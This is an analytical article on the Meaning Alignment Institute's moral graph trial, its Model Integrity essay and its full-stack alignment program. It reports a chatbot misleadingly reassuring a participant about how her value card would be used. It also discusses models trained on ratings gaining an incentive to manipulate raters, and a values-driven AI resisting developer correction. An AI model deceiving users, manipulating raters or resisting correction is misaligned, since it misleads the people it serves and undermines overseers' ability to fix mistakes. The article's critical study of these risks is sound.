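To find the winning values in a context, the researchers used PageRank, the algorithm Google built to rank web pages. An arrow counts for more if it comes from a card that other arrows point to. Suppose participants judge A wiser than B, and D wiser than A. A and D each receive one arrow, so a simple count would leave them tied. With PageRank's usual settings, B scores about 0.18, A 0.34 and D 0.47, because D also benefits from the judgment that put A above B. This assumes that wisdom is transitive, so that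 D is also wiser than B. The researchers saw evidence for this over a single step and said that it needed more research.

### One participant's answer about abortion

An appendix reproduces the conversation that began with the reply to the abortion question that a language model rated most ideological. The participant wrote that the girl should do what Jesus would want and that an abortion would be murder. When asked for a personal experience, she recalled a time in college when she thought she was pregnant. She said she would have had an abortion because she was scared and thinking mainly of herself, but that her faith had since matured and she now turned to the Bible for guidance.

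From this the chatbot wrote a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. She agreed, but only for Christian users, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own.

The chatbot replied that the card was specific to her and "wouldn't be used to guide interactions with all users". She still refused. It asked again, this time only about her own conversations with ChatGPT. She answered "Yes but only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot thanked her for submitting her value.

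The reassurance was misleading, since the project was meant to build one shared target from everyone's cards. Her card went into a branch of the graph about religion, where the winning value was "Faith-anchored personal growth", under which ChatGPT should consider a person's own relationship with their faith and conscience. The authors present the case as a success, because a slogan had led to a value that others could endorse. But the card leaves out the condition she cared about most, and she agreed to it with a false understanding of how it would be used.

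### The trial with 500 Americans

The researchers recruited 500 people through Prolific, a site for paid research participants, and matched them to the US population by age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant took 15 minutes. The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with one small cycle, which they ignored when they ranked the values.

| What participants did or said | Share |
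|---|---|
| Arrived at a value card | 97% |
| Felt that a merged card represented them well | 95% |
| Felt well represented by the process | 89.1% |
| Thought their value had a fair place in the graph | 89% |
| Gained respect for other participants | 75.2% |
| Learned something about other people's values | 70.3% |

The paper describes the fairness figure in three ways. According to the abstract, 89% of participants thought the final graph was fair. The question reported in the main text was narrower. Participants saw their own card between one judged wiser and one judged less wise, and said whether its position was fair. According to an appendix, 89% of those whose value lost endorsed the winning value ahead of their own. This last claim is much stronger than the other two, and the question in the main text supports only the claim about a card's position.

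For comparison, the researchers ran two Polis discussions with 300 Americans each. One repeated Anthropic's request for general rules for a chatbot, and the other used the abortion question. Moral Graph Elicitation scored higher on every relevant survey question. That is good evidence that people prefer a long, attentive interview to voting on strangers' one-line comments, but we can infer little from it about which method would produce a better model. In its first account of the trial, *OpenAI x DFT* (2023), the Meaning Alignment Institute similarly warned that satisfaction would probably fall once a graph had real consequences that some people disliked.

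The researchers also looked for signs that values held by people with relevant experience rise in the ranking. They found 60 conversations in which participants mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The most common value among them, "Informed Autonomy", climbed in the PageRank ordering as more judgments came in, but slipped slightly when the researchers counted direct votes. One well-documented value is weak support for the abstract's claim that expert values "often" rise in this way.

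To test whether the cards generalize, the researchers showed participants a mix of cards written for their own scenario and for the other two. Participants picked 38.2% of the cards from their own scenario and 38.3% of the others. The researchers took this to mean that values carry over to new situations. It could equally mean that the cards are too general to distinguish advice about abortion from advice about homework, which would count against the claim that they are fine-grained.

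### How much did GPT-4 decide?

GPT-4 interviewed the participants and wrote the stories they judged, and the researchers also used prompted models to merge cards and rate how ideological the answers were. The stories are the biggest concern, because the researchers prompted GPT-4 to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Participants might have agreed with the story more than with the ranking. The researchers acknowledged this and said more work was needed to find out how far a convincing story can sway people. One test would be to give half the participants a story in which the same person moves in the opposite direction.

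The arrows also rest on few judgments. With three stories each, 500 participants could make at most 1,500 judgments, or about 15 for each of the 100 arrows. That is enough to see a lopsided majority, but not to tell much about how Republicans and Democrats differ on a particular pair of values. All the participants were American, and the authors did not know whether the method would work as well in Nigeria or China.

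Persuasion becomes a more serious concern with superintelligence, because the authors hoped that a highly capable AI could propose new values and arrows for people to check. In 2023, Edelman and Klingefjord had listed what this would require: the AI must not be able to make an arbitrary change sound wise, people must be able to follow its reasoning, and a long series of acceptable steps must not lead to a bizarre result. The trial tested none of these, and it is already somewhat doubtful that GPT-4 meets the first.

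A reader of Lowe's announcement questioned another claim, that values are less prone than preferences to over-optimization, which means optimizing a measure so hard that the results no longer match what people wanted. The reader argued that training a model hard to produce text that people rate highly on a value card would still give it an incentive to manipulate the raters. Lowe had worried in 2023 about models that learn to sound good to humans, and changing what the raters look for does not remove that incentive.

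The paper did not test this, because nobody had yet trained a model on the graph. The authors prompted GPT-4 to look up suitable cards and follow them in an example dialogue with a parent whose child refuses his medication. They said they were training a model on a larger graph and would soon know whether users preferred it. Klingefjord's final report on the *Wise AI* grant says that the money came from other sources but gives no results.

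### Model integrity and the case for obedience

In December 2024 the institute released a trained model, WiseLLaMa-8B, alongside *Model Integrity*, an essay by Edelman and Klingefjord. Lowe gave them comments on the essay and reposted it. WiseLLaMa-8B was a version of Meta's small open model Llama 3.1. Its training data came from a stronger AI model, which identified what would be wise to attend to in each situation and wrote replies to match, rather than from the 500 participants. In a small study, 78 crowd workers found WiseLLaMa-8B's replies more interesting and novel, though Edelman and Klingefjord called this result far from conclusive.

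Edelman and Klingefjord wrote that a model has integrity if it acts consistently on clear values that people can inspect, so they know where to trust it. They contrasted this with compliance, in which a model follows a rulebook and a hierarchy of instructions. Many people, they wrote, want an assistant to be compliant but a cofounder to have integrity. They argued that rules don't cover every case, so someone has to revise them. Meta's Oversight Board, for example, had led to about 200 changes in the company's content rules in four years. Values can also help an agent find options that its instructions did not foresee. An agent looking for a festival site might learn that a landowner cares about restoring the land and offer part of the proceeds for that.

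Critics of this approach think following instructions is easier to achieve and safer. An AI whose main goal is to follow instructions will also follow an instruction to stop, or to undo a misunderstanding, so its developers can correct their mistakes. An AI that pursues values directly may resist correction if those values are slightly wrong, and the error may grow as the AI learns and gains power. Companies will probably choose obedient systems anyway, and could later use them to help work out what human values are. One critic wrote that people who say they want a cofounder with integrity often change their minds when that cofounder fights them for control of the company.

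The institute's best answer is that replacing people with perfectly obedient machines would remove a safeguard against bad orders. In the *Wise AI* proposal, Klingefjord pointed out that people sometimes refuse to launch missiles or carry out profitable but unethical plans, and that society depends on this. *Model Integrity* adds that people can inspect written values and find errors before they rely on a model.

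Neither argument includes a way to correct a powerful model after something has gone wrong. The essay's approach may even make correction harder, because a model's values are meant to keep guiding it in unusual and artificially induced conditions, which would be dangerous if those values were mistaken. One reader suggested a compromise in which a model acts like a principled cofounder toward its users but accepts correction from its developers. That would make mistakes easier to fix, but the developers would again have the final say over the model's values.

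## Aligning institutions as well as AI: work since 2025

Companies and governments with goals of their own deploy most AI systems, whether those systems follow orders or act on written values. Since 2025, Lowe has worked on changing those organizations as well as the AI. On July 11, 2025, he announced on Bluesky (ryantlowe.bsky.social, 2025) a research program called full-stack alignment, which aims to simultaneously align AI systems and the institutions around them with what people value. He called it "the most ambitious project I've ever undertaken".

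Lowe, Edelman and colleagues set out the case in *Full-Stack Alignment*, a position paper for a 2025 workshop at ICML, a large machine-learning conference. Lowe is first author of that version and of the one for a NeurIPS workshop that December. The version that Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) posted online the same month has 33 authors, with Edelman first and Lowe third. In the ICML abstract, Lowe and colleagues wrote that even an AI perfectly aligned with its operator's intentions "will lead to dangerous outcomes" inside misaligned institutions. Edelman and colleagues softened this to "can lead to bad outcomes" in the online version.

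Eight of the 33 are core contributors, so it is hard to credit particular arguments to Lowe. Some of the ideas clearly started with other people. Edelman had worked for about a decade on what a recommendation system would need to know about people to serve them well. Tan Zhi-Xuan, an MIT researcher, had already co-written a critique of preferences in AI alignment and developed a mathematical model of social norms. The account of values came from the 2024 paper by Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman. Lowe's most visible contributions are leading the workshop versions and presenting the program in public.

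### Why an obedient AI can still do harm

The argument extends the 2024 paper's case against relying on intent alignment. An AI's operator is usually an institution, whose incentives, such as revenue or winning elections, can differ from what people value. A perfectly obedient AI pursues those incentives too, and more effectively as it becomes more capable. Edelman and colleagues give the example of trading bots that follow the letter of financial rules while exploiting gaps in them.

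Their main example is a social network that a person joins to find meaningful connection. The recommendation system can't observe connection, so it tracks engagement, such as clicks. The company counts daily active users, and investors look at quarterly revenue. Each figure is a plausible summary of the one before, but by the end nobody can tell whether the person made a friend. Someone who scrolls alone for three hours every night improves every figure. In the Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Full-Stack Alignment*, Klingefjord, Edelman and Lowe describe similar losses when hospitals turn a patient's well-being into billable procedures and employers turn pride in good work into performance indicators.

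Edelman and colleagues add two reasons why these problems last. First, shared goals become hard to express once everyone is arguing about a metric. For example, parents and politicians may debate how to raise test scores and never discuss whether schools produce creative citizens. Second, voters and regulators take years to correct a mistake, while technology changes much faster.

Most of this is hard to dispute, and people made similar complaints about companies long before AI. The claim that institutions fail partly because they represent values badly is more contestable. A social network could already ask its users whether they feel less lonely, but if reducing their loneliness meant losing advertising revenue, a richer description of it would not give the company a reason to help them. Better information helps only where someone has the power and the incentive to act on it, so the program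 depends heavily on its proposals for changing institutions.

### Preferences, text and thick models

Edelman and colleagues compare three ways of representing what people value. The first, which they call preferentist modeling, uses rankings or utility functions (numbers assigned to outcomes). The rankings must be consistent (someone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C), but they omit where a preference came from and what justifies it. Edelman and colleagues put RLHF in this category, along with kidney exchanges, school-choice systems and recommendation engines that maximize engagement.

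They object first that preferences mix values with everything else that affects a choice. If someone puts their career ahead of their relationships, the ranking is the same whether they are ambitious or under pressure from their family. Preferences also leave out reasons. One group might want free speech because it helps people find the truth, and another might want limits on harmful speech because it threatens people's dignity. The groups could debate those reasons, but a ranking shows only that they disagree, as if one liked tea and the other coffee. For the same reason, a model of preferences cannot show why the rejection of slavery was moral progress, because it registers only that people's rankings changed.

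The third objection concerns social life. People bow or applaud because that is how their society shows respect or appreciation. An economist can explain this by adding a private reward for bowing, but that leaves out what the bow means. Many people also decide whether to vote by asking what would happen if everyone reasoned as they do, which is hard to describe as maximizing their own preferences.

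*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) identifies a further weakness. Someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday may have had no preference between them, but the choice will still look like a preference in the data. The paper predicts that preference-based methods will stay important, partly because behavioral data are abundant.

The second approach, values-as-text, describes values in ordinary language without specifying what a value is or how values relate to one another. Examples are Anthropic's Constitutional AI and OpenAI's Model Spec, a document describing how its models should behave. Suppose a student asks a model instructed to be helpful for the answers to a take-home exam. The model could give the answers, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the concepts without giving answers. The word "helpful" doesn't determine which, so the model relies on patterns from its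 training and may respond differently next time. If developers add "but be safe" after an accident, the model may start refusing all medical questions. Values written as text can also include slogans, or a model's own suggestions that a user simply accepted.

Thick models of value are the proposed alternative. They specify what form a value or norm takes while leaving open which ones people should hold, much as a grammar defines a sentence without dictating what anyone says. The authors set three requirements:

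- They should be more robust to distortion, separating values such as love or responsibility from passing tastes, fads and addictions.
- They should represent norms and goals that people share, as well as individual ones.
- They should generalize, keeping the reasons behind a value so that an AI or a regulator can apply it to a new situation.

The cards behind the moral graph are one example, since they define a value by what a person attends to when choosing. Zhi-Xuan's work on norms is another. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 325*, Edelman explained it with the example of a self-driving car that has to learn the rules of the road by watching other drivers. The car first infers where each driver wants to go, then looks for moments when drivers set that goal aside, such as stopping at a stop sign on an empty road. A regular pattern of such exceptions is evidence of a norm. This makes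 "norm" precise enough for a machine to look for one, and distinguishes norms from things everybody happens to want.

The contrast with text is less sharp than it appears. Edelman told Rutt that he has no objection to writing values down, as long as the writer has a theory of values for deciding how much to include. The moral graph's cards are themselves short texts that a language model has to interpret. They may narrow the possible readings, but they don't provide the guarantees that the authors fault ordinary text for lacking. Nobody can yet prove that a model following a value card will never give dangerous advice.

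### Five applications

Edelman and colleagues propose using thick models in five areas, three involving individual AI agents and two involving institutions.

| Application | Failure it should prevent | Proposed approach |
|---|---|---|
| Value stewardship | An assistant hears "healthy living" and optimizes biomarkers for a user who wants to enjoy being active | Find out which values lie behind a request and help the user act on them |
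| Normative competence | An AI moderator bans members of a minority for reclaiming a slur | Learn a community's norms and ask whether a rule's enforcement is justifiable to those affected |
| Win-win negotiation | AI agents escalate a small trade dispute into sanctions and cyberattacks | Let agents make commitments based on values, so that others can predict how they will act |
| Meaning-preserving economy | Companies profit from products that make people's lives worse | Pay companies for the benefit they bring to customers |
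| Democratic regulation at AI speed | A company's AI gets permits for a project that displaces many people before they can respond | Have AI representatives negotiate using a structured account of constituents' values |

The economic proposal responds to a worry that companies and governments could lose a reason to invest in people's welfare when AI does most of the work. They currently have that reason because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. The proposal compares this loss to the situation in states that live on oil revenue, which have often neglected their citizens despite great wealth.

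They propose an AI "market intermediary" that would bargain with suppliers on behalf of a large group of consumers. Instead of paying a subscription, the group would pay a supplier according to how much it had helped members, judged by their own values. For example, a fitness provider would be paid for its members' lasting vitality.

Suppose a gym has 1,000 members who each pay $30 a month. It earns $30,000 a month whether or not they turn up, and it saves money on those who stay home. If an intermediary representing all of them instead offers $10 a member plus $40 for each member who benefits, the gym earns $22,000 if 300 benefit and $34,000 if 600 do, which gives it a financial reason to help more of them.

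The authors think this could fix several market failures. AI could assess benefits that were previously too expensive to measure, a large group could bargain with a supplier that no single customer could influence, and open assessments would show consumers what they were getting.

But the gym would also have new ways to cheat, such as recruiting people who were already healthy or coaching members to give good answers. It might also get credit when a member felt better because of a new job. The assessment would be another learned prediction of human judgment, like InstructGPT's reward model, and suppliers would have a financial reason to exploit its mistakes. The intermediary would also become a powerful organization with its own incentives. Edelman and colleagues list resistance to manipulation as an open question, along with who should bear the risk when a benefit takes years to appear.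 They also suggest taxing harmful economic activity at a higher rate, which would still require someone to measure the harm.

Klingefjord and Edelman described market intermediaries in the Meaning Alignment Institute's newsletter in June 2025. In August they were seeking testers for a social app that they planned to use for research on the idea.

### Who decides what counts as a value?

Economists have long known that people's choices can be a poor guide to their interests. Some exclude choices made under conditions such as addiction. Others use "laundered" preferences, corrected for bias and missing information, or ask what people want to want. If a smoker buys cigarettes every day but wishes they could quit, economists who make these corrections can ignore the purchases and count the wish.

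Edelman and colleagues reply that the correction relies on a judgment from outside the theory. Someone has to decide that addiction disqualifies a choice and falling in love does not, and a ranking of options gives no basis for that decision. They are right, but the same is true of thick models, since someone has to decide what counts as a value before an AI can separate values from cravings. With thick models, though, people make this judgment openly and in advance, so others can argue about it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes a related difficulty. People's preferences have several layers, which change through contact with AI, and it is unclear which layer should have authority. Anyone building a thick model also has to choose a layer.

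The group says its approach is pluralistic because it imposes no single vision of a good life. Rutt asked Edelman how the group could avoid building in its own values. Edelman suggested checking that a model can represent values people already hold and cannot represent things that plainly aren't values, such as the words "purple flamingos". That would catch a badly designed model, but it works only where people already agree on what counts as a value. For example, someone who thinks a religious command binds them whether or not it makes anyone's life better might reject the 2024 paper's definition because it ties values to living well.

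The program therefore allows for many different values but is much less flexible about what counts as a value. Its definition still leaves room for many ways of life, and any institution that acts on values needs a working definition. But the people who write the definition have power over everyone whose values the system will represent, and Edelman and colleagues do not say who should have that power or how others could challenge them.

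*Position* (2026), a workshop paper on aligning AI to aspirations, takes nearly the opposite approach. It calls for fixed minimum standards of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, with room for different values only once those are met, because even coherent and widely accepted preferences can lead a society toward collapse. This gives developers clearer instructions, but requiring AI to obey the law ties it to existing institutions, which full-stack alignment is supposed to change.

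Readers on an online forum raised similar doubts in the thread *Full-Stack Alignment Paper / Idea from Edelman, Lowe et al*. One asked what happens if people have the wrong values and cannot recognize it. The moral graph has no independent check for this, since it relies on participants to judge which values are wiser. The same reader thought the paper covered alignment from individuals up to governments but neglected relations between institutions at the same level. That is slightly unfair, because one of the five applications is negotiation between AI agents, but competition is still a serious gap. A social network that gave up some engagement for its users' sake could lose those users to a rival that didn't, and the paper doesn't explain how the first companies or countries to adopt its ideas would survive. Another reader liked the group's work on values but doubted that it would do much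 for AI alignment.

### From the paper to the institutions grid

Edelman and colleagues write that people are already using thick models in AI alignment and institution design. In their comparison table, however, they describe the approach as "still mostly theoretical", with few existing implementations. Their main worked example is the 2023 trial of the moral graph. They report that 89% of its participants found both the process and the output fair, which again goes beyond what the survey asked.

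Progress can be judged against an earlier plan by the Full Stack Alignment Task Force, which includes Zhi-Xuan and the institute's team. The plan moves from basic research to agreement among experts, then to real-world use and wide adoption, with the institute coordinating a larger group of researchers and policymakers. The institute counted more than 30 researchers in the program at its launch, most of whom had jobs elsewhere. *Aligning to context*, an entry in an outside survey of alignment research, estimates that the equivalent of five full-time people work on the broader approach, and names Lowe among them.

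In 2026 the group was mostly working on the first two stages. That February the institute brought 25 researchers to Paris for a one-day workshop on institutions for a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can. They came from fields including law, economics, political philosophy and climate policy, and from organizations such as Google DeepMind, Oxford and Berkeley. One aim was to find out how much they agreed on what institutions such a world would need and how to tell whether a design had succeeded.

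The institute's AGI Institutions Grid, which grew out of this work, is a chart of institutional designs that the group thinks need to exist. Its rows run from dealings between two parties up to the whole world, and its columns are functions such as protecting rights or setting incentives. Klingefjord presented it to a seminar on online governance in May (*AGI Institutions Grid*, 2026). Readers can use the chart to find gaps where nobody has proposed an institution, but it is not evidence that any of the proposed ones would work.

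In March, FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, held a workshop in London for more than 200 researchers, policymakers and others. According to *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), Lowe argued there on behalf of the Meaning Alignment Institute that alignment requires building institutions through which many AI systems and people can coordinate, as well as aligning individual systems. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar who had commented on drafts of the full-stack paper, made a nearer-term proposal that doesn't require first settling what a value is. She wants independent organizations to verify that AI systems meet safety standards, with support from existing tools such as liability law and insurance.

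Lowe has also experimented with coordination on a smaller scale. He and Max Roth hosted a Paris workshop, Connecting Intelligence's *An experiment in collective intelligence for AI alignment*, where people worried about AI designed and played games together before returning to the hard problems. The organizers thought isolation and burnout made those problems harder to solve.

Other groups have reached similar conclusions about institutions. In *on reverse alignment* (September 2026), RadicalxChange backed the economist E. Glen Weyl's agenda for new institutions, norms and skills that would let societies use AI safely and share its benefits. Weyl's coalition has listed 12 "grand challenges", and RadicalxChange is contributing to the one on democracy.
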